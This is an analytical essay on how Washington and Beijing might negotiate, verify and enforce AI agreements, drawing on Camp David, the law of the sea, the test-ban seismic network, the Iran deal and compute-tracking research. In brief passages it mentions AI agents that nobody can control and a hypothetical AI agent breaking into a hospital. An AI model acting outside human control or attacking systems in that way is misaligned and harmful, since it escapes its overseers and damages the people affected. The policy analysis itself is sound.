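When both sides want the same thing and only one can have it, redrafting cannot help, so negotiators look for other things to exchange. Egypt wanted back the whole Sinai peninsula, which Israel had occupied since 1967, and Israel wanted to keep Egyptian tanks away from its border. Dividing Sinai between them would have disappointed both. The agreement returned all of it to Egypt and barred most Egyptian forces from the part nearest Israel.

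The UN conference on the law of the sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982, combined such exchanges with a single text negotiated by some 150 states. Coastal states gained control of the resources up to 200 nautical miles from their shores, while naval powers kept the right to pass through straits. Governments treated the bargain as a package, so no part was final until they had agreed on the whole. In 1982, 130 states voted for the convention and four against. The United States liked much of the convention but voted against it because of the rules on mining the deep seabed.

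An AI package could fail in the same way. If Beijing accepted a duty to report incidents only in return for better chips, the next American chip restriction would give it a reason to stop reporting. It would be safer for the two governments to agree separately on anything they both want, and to trade concessions only on subjects where one side would otherwise lose. The dialogue and the channel appeared in September as part of what Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* describes as an eight-point consensus, alongside a $30 billion tariff arrangement, but neither government presented the AI items as concessions made in return for the others.

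### Vague on purpose

Negotiators sometimes choose words that each side can read in its own way. When the United States and China established diplomatic relations in 1979, the English text of their joint communiqué said that the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text used *chengren*, which usually means "recognises". The US government told the Senate that it considered the English text binding. The two governments opened embassies without settling a question that neither would have conceded, but they have argued ever since about what the United States accepted.

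Sometimes the parties don't realise that they disagree. Carter left Camp David believing that Begin had promised to build no new settlements in the West Bank during the talks on Palestinian self-government, which could have taken years. Begin said that he had promised three months. The part of the accords on Egypt and Israel set out who would withdraw and when, and the resulting treaty of 1979 still holds. The part on the Palestinians provided for "full autonomy" without settling what land or powers this covered. Talks on it petered out in 1982, partly because of this vagueness and partly because the Palestinians had taken no part at Camp David.

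Ambiguity is most dangerous in a clause that somebody will soon have to apply. A vague preamble may never cause a dispute, because nobody has to act on it. But suppose a clause requires a warning after each serious AI incident, two such incidents occur a year, and each has a one-in-five chance of falling where the two governments' definitions differ. The chance that none of the six incidents over three years is disputed is 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

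### Two names for one dialogue

The results of the September summit were ambiguous, and the two governments published them in nearly identical texts. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes passages from the texts that the White House published on 25 September and China's State Council published the next day. The passages differ in a few words, and both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

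| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject of the channel | SI incidents | AI incidents |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |

The texts are too alike for the two governments to have written them independently. Officials presumably agreed on the sentences and let each side choose the name. Trump got the term he wanted, and Xi did not have to change China's official vocabulary for him.

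Beijing neither confirmed nor denied the White House's claim that both leaders had adopted Trump's term. Its foreign ministry said that China "attaches importance to" the American position and "respects the US side's wording", which did not commit China to using the term. Two days later a ministry spokesman was still calling the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

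The spokesman called the dialogue a path towards global AI governance and wanted the UN to have the central role. The shared sentences mention neither this view nor Washington's opposition to global governance, so each government could present the talks as support for its own policy. The two governments will have to face this disagreement only if the dialogue produces a rule and someone proposes taking it to the UN.

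The names "SI" and "AI" may cause trouble sooner. Trump uses SI as another word for AI, but researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, which most of them think does not yet exist. An American official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that it was not an SI incident because an ordinary model had caused it. InfoCom describes SI as covering the "emerging technologies" in the agreement, which does not settle whether older systems count. Adding a sentence that says SI and AI mean the same thing in this agreement would prevent the argument and let both governments keep their own terms.

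The difference in dates is a smaller problem. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen satisfies both versions, if it was the promised exchange.

An incident would still have needed a definition, whatever name had been chosen. Bessent has suggested discussing how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. These could become the first categories in a definition.

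### Wanting a standard but not the same one

Once two governments have their own definitions of an incident, each may want the other to adopt its definition. The political scientist Stephen Krasner examined such conflicts over radio, satellites and telecommunications in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). He found that states often agreed that a common rule would be better than none but disagreed about which rule to choose, because each possible rule favoured some states over others.

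Suppose the United States and China each have a test for dangerous AI models. A common test would let them compare scores, but each would prefer that the common test be its own, which its laboratories already use. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese.

| | China uses the American test | China uses the Chinese test |
|---|---|---|
| **United States uses the American test** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
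| **United States uses the Chinese test** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

Neither government would cheat once both used the same test, because switching alone would lower its payoff from 2 or 4 to 1. A limit on AI development is different, since a government might gain by secretly breaking its promise. With a shared test, the difficulty comes before agreement, when each government insists on its own test in the hope that the other will give way. If each insists three times out of four, they use the same test only 3/8 of the time, and each gets 1.75 on average. Either would have done better to accept the other's test at once and get 2.

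The governments could instead divide the subjects, for example by using an American test for hacking and a Chinese one for how models behave in different languages. If both subjects mattered equally, each government would get 3 on average. If they adopted both tests on the same day, neither would have to trust the other to take its turn later.

Krasner argued that power usually settles these conflicts. If most of the world's companies already used the American test, the United States might get a payoff of 2.5 even without China. It would then never accept the Chinese test, which would give it only 2, and China would do best to adopt the American one. Powerful states can also decide who takes part, act first so that others have to adapt, or tie the choice to something else the weaker side needs.

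The ITU's 2025 benchmarking standard can be seen as an attempt to act first. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are supposed to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist. Bucknall and colleagues write that this gives Chinese authorities a pretext to impose ITU standards, many of them promoted by Chinese companies, on foreign companies in China. They add that such misuse is the exception and that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

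### What ISO and IEC have agreed on AI

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have written the main international standards on AI through SC 42, a joint committee they set up in 2017. The American national standards body runs the committee's secretariat. SC 42's first chair, Wael William Diab, worked for Huawei when he took the post, and the committee held its first full meeting in Beijing in April 2018.

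Each country's standards body has one vote. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. So neither the United States nor China can block a standard alone, though either could in a body that required consensus.

In 2022 the committee published ISO/IEC 22989, which defines basic AI terms. In 2023 it published guidance on managing risks and ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. The organisation has to assess the risks of its AI, assign responsibility for them and check its own work. Outside auditors can certify that it meets these requirements. China adopted 42001 as a national standard in 2024, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025.

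Krasner's argument helps to explain this achievement between rivals. Any company can follow a management procedure without abandoning its own technology, so the choice of procedure creates few winners and losers. For the same reason, 42001 is a weak substitute for a frontier safety rule. It sets no level of danger at which a company must stop, and two certified laboratories may judge the same model quite differently. A common danger threshold would delay some companies more than others, and their governments would fight over where to set it.

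European standards bodies were not satisfied with the procedure in ISO/IEC 42001 and are writing a separate quality-management standard for the EU's AI Act. This is partly because the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation judge risks largely in terms of its own objectives. A developer selling in Europe may therefore need to follow both standards.

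## Checking compliance and answering violations

Outside auditors check whether a company follows ISO/IEC 42001, and it does little harm if they take a year. Governments that had agreed to hold back frontier AI would need to detect violations much sooner. The theory of repeated games can be used to work out how much sooner.

### How late is too late

Suppose two governments promise restraint, and each gets a payoff of R every period, say three months, while both keep the promise. A government that cheats in secret gets a larger payoff, T, for *k* periods, until its rival finds out. The agreement then collapses, and from then on both race and get P, which is less than R. Let *d* be the weight that a government puts on the next period relative to the current one. If *d* is 0.9, a gain in three months counts for nine-tenths as much as the same gain today.

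Holding back for good is worth R + *d*R + *d*²R + …, which adds up to R / (1 − *d*). Cheating is worth T for *k* periods and P after that:

T(1 − *d*ᵏ) / (1 − *d*) + P*d*ᵏ / (1 − *d*).

Restraint is at least as good when R ≥ T − (T − P)*d*ᵏ, and so when

*d*ᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If the rival detects a violation after one period, restraint holds as long as *d* is at least 0.5. If detection takes four periods, *d* has to be at least about 0.84, because 0.84⁴ is roughly 0.5. A government whose *d* is 0.75 would keep the agreement if its rival could detect a violation within three months (one period), and break it if its rival needed a year (four periods).

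Detection doesn't have to be certain to deter cheating. A government with a *d* of 0.9 would cheat if it knew that its rival would find out after exactly eight periods, because 0.9⁸ is only 0.43. But if it faced a one-in-eight chance of discovery in every period, which also averages eight periods, it would do better to comply, because discovery might come at once and early losses count most. This favours surprise inspections over an annual visit on a known date.

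Fast progress in AI changes every term, mostly for the worse. T rises if a few months of secret work produce models that help to build the next ones. With T = 9, a government that could cheat undetected for four periods would need a *d* of at least 0.93 to keep complying. R may also rise as the AI that the agreement allows becomes more useful, but probably by less than T. Leaders who expect somebody to win soon will put less weight on later cooperation, which lowers *d*. And *k* grows if better algorithms let a cheater do the same work with fewer chips, which are harder to find.

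P could rise or fall. A more dangerous race lowers P and makes cheating less tempting. If P were −3 and T still 5, a *d* of 0.71 would be enough to deter cheating at four periods. But the formula assumes that the cheat and its victim race on equal terms after the breakdown. If the cheat keeps its head start, its own P is higher, and once that P reaches 3, the same as R, no *d* below 1 will deter it.

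Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model the head start a cheater gains. Mutual restraint is worth 1 to each side, winning the race 1.5, and losing it 0. An uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, also worth 0. If *w* is the chance that the side that cheats first wins, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × *w*, which is less than the 1 from restraint when *w* is below 0.74. Fast detection keeps *w* close to one half, because the other side can start racing almost at once. But if winning is worth 2, *w* has to stay below 0.56, and even a small head start would make cheating tempting. The model also gives defeat by a rival the same value as catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit makes agreements look somewhat more stable than they would be.

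In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) estimate that making a check ten times faster usually costs about ten times as much. They add that extra speed eventually stops being useful. If governments need several days to decide how to respond to a violation, finding it a few hours earlier won't help much.

### How seismologists prepared a test ban

Because the 1963 test ban left underground explosions legal, the nuclear powers went on testing, averaging about one test a week for thirty years. Seismologists could in principle detect these tests from abroad. An explosion pushes the rock outwards in all directions, while an earthquake slides two blocks of rock past each other, so an explosion sends out strong compression waves and comparatively weak surface waves. Seismologists can also work out where a tremor began by comparing when it reached different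 stations, and a tremor that began deeper than anyone can drill must be natural.

Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva in 1958 to design a system for detecting nuclear tests, but they had very little data because there had been only one underground test. Lasting work began on 22 July 1976, when the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts (Conference on Disarmament, *Rapport intérimaire à la Conférence du désarmement sur la quarante-quatrième session*, 1996). The group's members came to include Americans, Soviets, Chinese, Indians, Pakistanis and Iranians, according to a United Nations document from the early 1990s.

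The Ad Hoc Group's task was to specify a worldwide system, with its stations, data centres and costs, and not to negotiate a ban. *Report of the fourth meeting of the Ad Hoc Group* (Basham, 1977) describes how, a year after the group began, its members reached consensus on first drafts of the remaining chapters of their report. In their design, observatories would send readings over the network that weather services already used, and international centres would process them. A government gave away little by taking part, since its seismologists were already recording earthquakes and the recordings did not show how its weapons worked.

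The group then tested the design. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), countries in the first trial, in 1984, mainly exchanged measurements, such as a wave's arrival time and strength. In the second, which the group planned in 1987, they also exchanged the full recordings. The third began full operation on 1 January 1995, while governments were negotiating a comprehensive ban. Ringdal (1996) credits the group with making seismic monitoring the most developed of the four technologies proposed for checking the ban. The other three detect sound in the air, sound in the oceans, and radioactive particles and gases.

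The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has an international data centre that sends recordings and analyses to member states but leaves each government to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. A government that distrusts the others can therefore use the data without accepting the others' judgement, and the scientists don't have to rule against the states that pay them.

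The system's designers wanted it to detect an explosion of about one kiloton anywhere in the world, and in many places it can detect smaller ones. When North Korea carried out its first test in 2006, with a yield below a kiloton, more than twenty stations recorded the tremor. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon consistent with a release from North Korea. The xenon mattered because a tremor alone can't show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical.

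Seismic monitoring can miss very small nuclear tests. India announced two on 13 May 1998, both below a kiloton, that seismologists abroad did not detect. A state can also weaken the tremor by setting off the explosion in a large cavity. In February 2026 an American official accused China of doing this in June 2020. The head of the treaty organisation replied that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. That did not settle the argument, because the alleged test might have been too small for the network to recognise.

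The treaty is still not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, have not done so. The monitoring network operates anyway, and Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026) counts only India, Pakistan and North Korea as having tested since 1996. Much of the great powers' restraint probably has other causes, such as computer simulations replacing many tests, but the network did make it very hard to carry out a militarily useful series of tests in secret.

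### What outsiders could check about AI

According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, but nobody has a comparable way to detect harm from AI in advance. Outsiders can measure the equipment, though, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.

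Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that what a party declares is true and allowed, and checking that it has not left anything out. A government that wants to cheat will do so where its rival checks worst, so excellent inspections of declared sites do little good if nobody looks for hidden ones.

| Method | What it can show | What secrets it exposes | Does it exist now? |
|---|---|---|---|
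| Tracking chips and data centres | Who holds large amounts of computing power, and where | Location and size of facilities | Largely, for big sites; not reliably for small ones |
| Checking records of training runs | Whether a model came from the run its developer declared, and whether any chip time is unexplained | Model weights, data and code, unless the check is sealed | Needs years of research |
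| Inspecting sites | Whether declared chips are present, unaltered or switched off | Layout, equipment and whatever inspectors see | Yes, if a government lets inspectors in |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether staff know of a violation of any kind | Whatever the staff are allowed to discuss | Yes, but its reliability is unknown |
| Joint testing of models | How a particular model performs on agreed tests | Little, if secure hardware hides both the model and the questions | Pilot projects only |

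Chips are easier to follow than most dangerous goods because few companies make them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) finds that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods covered by nuclear export controls, while many of the steps in making AI chips are each done by only one to three companies. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

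Chips that have already been sold are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is, and Epoch's public catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips. Analysts can reliably recognise a data centre by its cooling equipment in satellite images if it uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The evidence for that limit comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Below the limit, AI data centres look increasingly like ordinary buildings, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state could deliberately hide a much larger one.

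After finding a data centre, a checker would still need to learn what it is being used for. The developer would declare its training runs, and the checker would re-run randomly chosen parts to see whether the results matched. If 5% of the parts were false, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The checker would also compare the computing time the declared work should have taken with what the chips could have done, perhaps estimated from their power use. A large gap would suggest undeclared work.

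These methods could expose a company's most valuable secrets, so Baker and colleagues propose running the checks on computers that both sides guard. The side doing the checking would supply and guard the machines, while the side being checked would control what information left the building, ideally no more than a yes or no. Nobody has built such a facility for rival states.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, and that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the main drawback is that inspections take a lot of labour and don't provide continuous monitoring. Remote monitoring would help with both problems, but *An International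 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, warns that chip owners could probably get round today's versions. The treaty would therefore keep monitors on site or have the chips switched off until the technology improves.

Staff are a useful source of information about violations because training a frontier model usually involves hundreds of people. Suppose each person who knows of a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 87%, but if only 20 know, it is 18%. This assumes that they decide independently, so it overstates the chance where a government can frighten them all at once. Staff reports will also become less useful if AI systems take over more of the work, since fewer people will know about violations.

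Safety standards usually concern how a model behaves, and joint testing comes closest to checking that. Security features in some AI chips let a rival test a model without seeing it or revealing the questions to its developer. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy tools. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably defeat the current versions of these features. The tester would also have to confirm that the model it tested was the one in use, and a good score would be weak evidence of compliance if the test was poor.

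Rivals may distrust the checking device as much as they distrust each other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc make its own security processor, and that a chip work only when both processors agree. A secret weakness in one would be of little use unless the other were also compromised. This would cost more, and both sides would still have to trust the casing around the two processors.

The governments are further apart than the engineers. When asked in September 2026 about working with China on AI, Trump said "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News. Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI services to the public, The Indian Express reports, but no Chinese rule gives an independent outsider a continuing presence in a laboratory. Both governments would have to let foreigners see more than they have so far let domestic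 outsiders see.

### When the evidence is ambiguous

Most checks would find anomalies, such as a data centre using more power than its declared work needs, before they found proof of a violation. Baker and colleagues set out a series of increasingly severe responses. The checking side could ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, then ask for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, it could demand that the chips be switched off while it investigates, or impose part of a penalty. Partial penalties are meant to deter a government from committing many small violations, each too doubtful to punish.

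Settling a suspected violation can take years, as it did in one arms control case. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking satellites, and the two governments argued about it for years in a commission they had set up for such questions. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, conceded that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union dismantled it.

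The United States could argue for six years because it could see the radar and knew that one radar would not give the Soviet Union a working missile defence. An AI violation might give the violator an advantage before the first meeting about it ended, so the parties would need to decide in advance how to respond while still unsure whether a violation had occurred. Most research on AI verification stops before this point. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, say their analysis ends when somebody detects a violation.

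### Sanctions that return by themselves

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran shows how parties can agree on a penalty in advance. Iran accepted limits on its uranium enrichment and its stock of enriched uranium, and international inspectors checked that it kept to them. In return, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China agreed to lift many of their own sanctions and those of the UN.

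The Americans feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto a Security Council resolution restoring the UN sanctions. The negotiators therefore agreed that if a party complained of a serious violation, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not prevent the sanctions from returning. Iran announced that if they did return, it would consider itself free to stop keeping its side of the agreement.

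The agreement failed in a way this device did not cover. The inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the main limits. But Trump thought the terms were too weak and too short-lived, and in May 2018 he withdrew the United States from the agreement and restored American sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then began to exceed them step by step. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, far above the agreement's 3.67% limit and much closer to the 90% typical of weapons.

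In 2020 the Trump administration tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members objected that the United States could not use a procedure in an agreement it had left. Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China called this invalid, so even an automatic penalty depended on governments agreeing that it had taken effect.

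Better inspectors could not have prevented this, because Washington withdrew openly. In the formula's terms, Trump thought P was better than R because he expected renewed sanctions to get America a better deal. Even instant detection does not keep a government in an agreement it would rather do without. The penalties were also one-sided. The others could punish Iran automatically, but when the United States left, Iran's strongest response was to resume the activities the agreement had limited.

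An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would need to give each side a remedy if the other broke it. For example, the United States might release chips to China in stages as long as China kept to a limit, and China might suspend its own obligations in matching stages if the chips stopped. Staged exchanges reduce how much either side can lose at once, but they would not help a party that had already given up a lead it could not recover.

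### Trade with those who stay out

The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions as well as the fund that brought in China and India. Its members stopped importing ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members, and later certain products that contained them, such as refrigerators. They also stopped selling the chemicals to non-members. Non-members that could show they kept to the limits were exempt, which made it easier to defend the rule as protection for the ozone layer instead of for members' industries.

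The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions on non-members became stronger as more countries joined. A refrigerator maker in a country outside the protocol could do without a few small markets, but not without America, Europe and Japan. Once enough large markets had joined, staying out cost more than complying. South Korea, a major exporter, joined in 1992, partly for this reason. Every UN member eventually joined.

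The protocol also shows that slow detection can be tolerable when the harm develops slowly. In 2018 scientists monitoring the atmosphere reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. The next year another team traced a large part of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back. Discovery took about six years, but the ozone layer changes slowly, and the extra gas will probably delay its recovery only a little. AI changes much faster (ChatGPT had not been released six years ago), so a similar delay would be harder to tolerate.

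Belfield proposes a similar trade rule for AI, under which countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified that they regulated frontier AI properly. The United States and its partners already have some of the arrangements such a rule would need. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that ten countries, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and India, agreed in November to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology.

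Such a rule would probably influence the Gulf states or India more than China. The United States already refuses to sell China its best chips, so it can't threaten to withhold them. The controls would work as a penalty only if the United States first sold China the chips and was prepared to stop. China would also need to believe that the sales would continue if it complied. A Chinese spokeswoman responded to the November declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings", which suggests that China sees these rules as part of the rivalry.

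### Partners, cheats and spoilers

Some violators want better terms, while others reject any agreement. The political scientist Stephen Stedman studied attempts to end civil wars in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997). He defined spoilers as leaders and parties who believe that a negotiated peace threatens their power, outlook and interests, and who use violence to undermine it. Limited spoilers want something specific, such as recognition or safety. Total spoilers want complete power and treat any compromise as a tactic. Greedy spoilers expand or reduce their demands depending on what they think they can get.

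Stedman thinks mediators should first work out what the spoiler wants. A limited spoiler may settle if it gets the one thing it needs, and a greedy one needs to learn that it will be punished for breaking the rules. A total spoiler will use concessions to grow stronger, so the others should defeat it or go ahead without it. In Angola, Jonas Savimbi returned to war after losing the 1992 election. Diplomats kept offering him inducements, which Stedman thinks made matters worse. When the Khmer Rouge refused to disarm in Cambodia, the UN held the 1993 election without it. The group was left out of the new government and later fell apart.

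Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major objected in 2007 that what spoilers can do matters more than what they are like. A leader who would seek total power if he had a strong army may seem to have limited aims while he is weak. Greenhill and Major advise changing what the spoiler could gain. This is safer when nobody can tell what the leader wants, as is usually the case in AI, but Stedman's distinction between total and limited spoilers still helps in deciding whether to offer anything. Russia's withdrawal from the Black Sea grain arrangement remains hard to classify, since Moscow presented its demands as limited and may have been using each renewal to see what more it could get.

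Stedman distinguished among spoilers who use violence to undermine peace agreements. Nobody is using violence to stop an AI standard, but his distinctions still apply to quieter sabotage. Suppose a laboratory hides an accident it had a duty to report. If it was afraid of being sued, legal protection for reporting might bring it back into compliance. If it was testing how much it could hide, a fine would work better. If its leaders believe that every safety rule lets the other country win, neither will help for long, and the agreement has to work without relying on what that laboratory says.

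### Can AI promises be checked in time?

Sceptics argue that none of this will be ready when it matters. Scher and Thiergart concede that most verification methods need years of research, and Baker and colleagues say much the same of the technical ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* adds that the longer AI capabilities advance before an agreement, the harder monitoring becomes. The seismologists had 18 years between their first meeting and the start of serious treaty negotiations, and the physics of explosions did not change while they worked. AI would have changed by the time researchers finished building instruments to measure it.

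A lasting limit on how powerful AI may be would probably become impossible to enforce, as Baker and colleagues accept, because chips get more plentiful each year and algorithms need fewer of them. They see verification as a way for governments to watch the most advanced AI while preparing defences against capabilities that will eventually spread.

Narrower duties are easier to check. To enforce a cap on how many AI chips a country may own, checkers have to find the chips but don't need to know what the chips are used for. A duty to run certain tests before releasing a model is easier still, because the developer can prove that it ran them. Proving that nobody did something forbidden is much harder, since the checker has to look everywhere. Negotiators can therefore get more from today's methods by asking the parties to test, report and admit inspectors than by asking them to refrain from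 something.

Some narrow promises are hard to check. The reported understanding in Shenzhen, that a human should be involved in starting any major military operation, covers a single decision, but that decision is made inside a command system that no rival will ever inspect. Compliance with the incident channel is easier to check, because an attack leaves evidence with its victim. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital and Washington did not report it, Chinese investigators might well find the agent and realize that Washington had stayed silent. They would have no such evidence of an accident that stayed within the United States.

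Even the incident channel requires domestic preparation first. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, it was not yet operating and officials were still contacting one another directly, according to Reuters sources cited by VOA. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American companies to report AI safety incidents to the government. The main federal body that tests AI has a budget of about $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. China has much wider powers over its companies, but it divides AI supervision among several agencies and has no specialised central body for AI safety.

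Narrow rules can also push dangerous activity to where nobody is checking. The 1963 test-ban treaty drove tests underground, which ended most of the radioactive fallout, the public's main fear, but did little to slow the development of new weapons. Similarly, an AI agreement that covered only training runs above a certain size would give companies a reason to get more out of smaller runs, and negotiators would have to revise the threshold far more often than the test-ban powers revised theirs.
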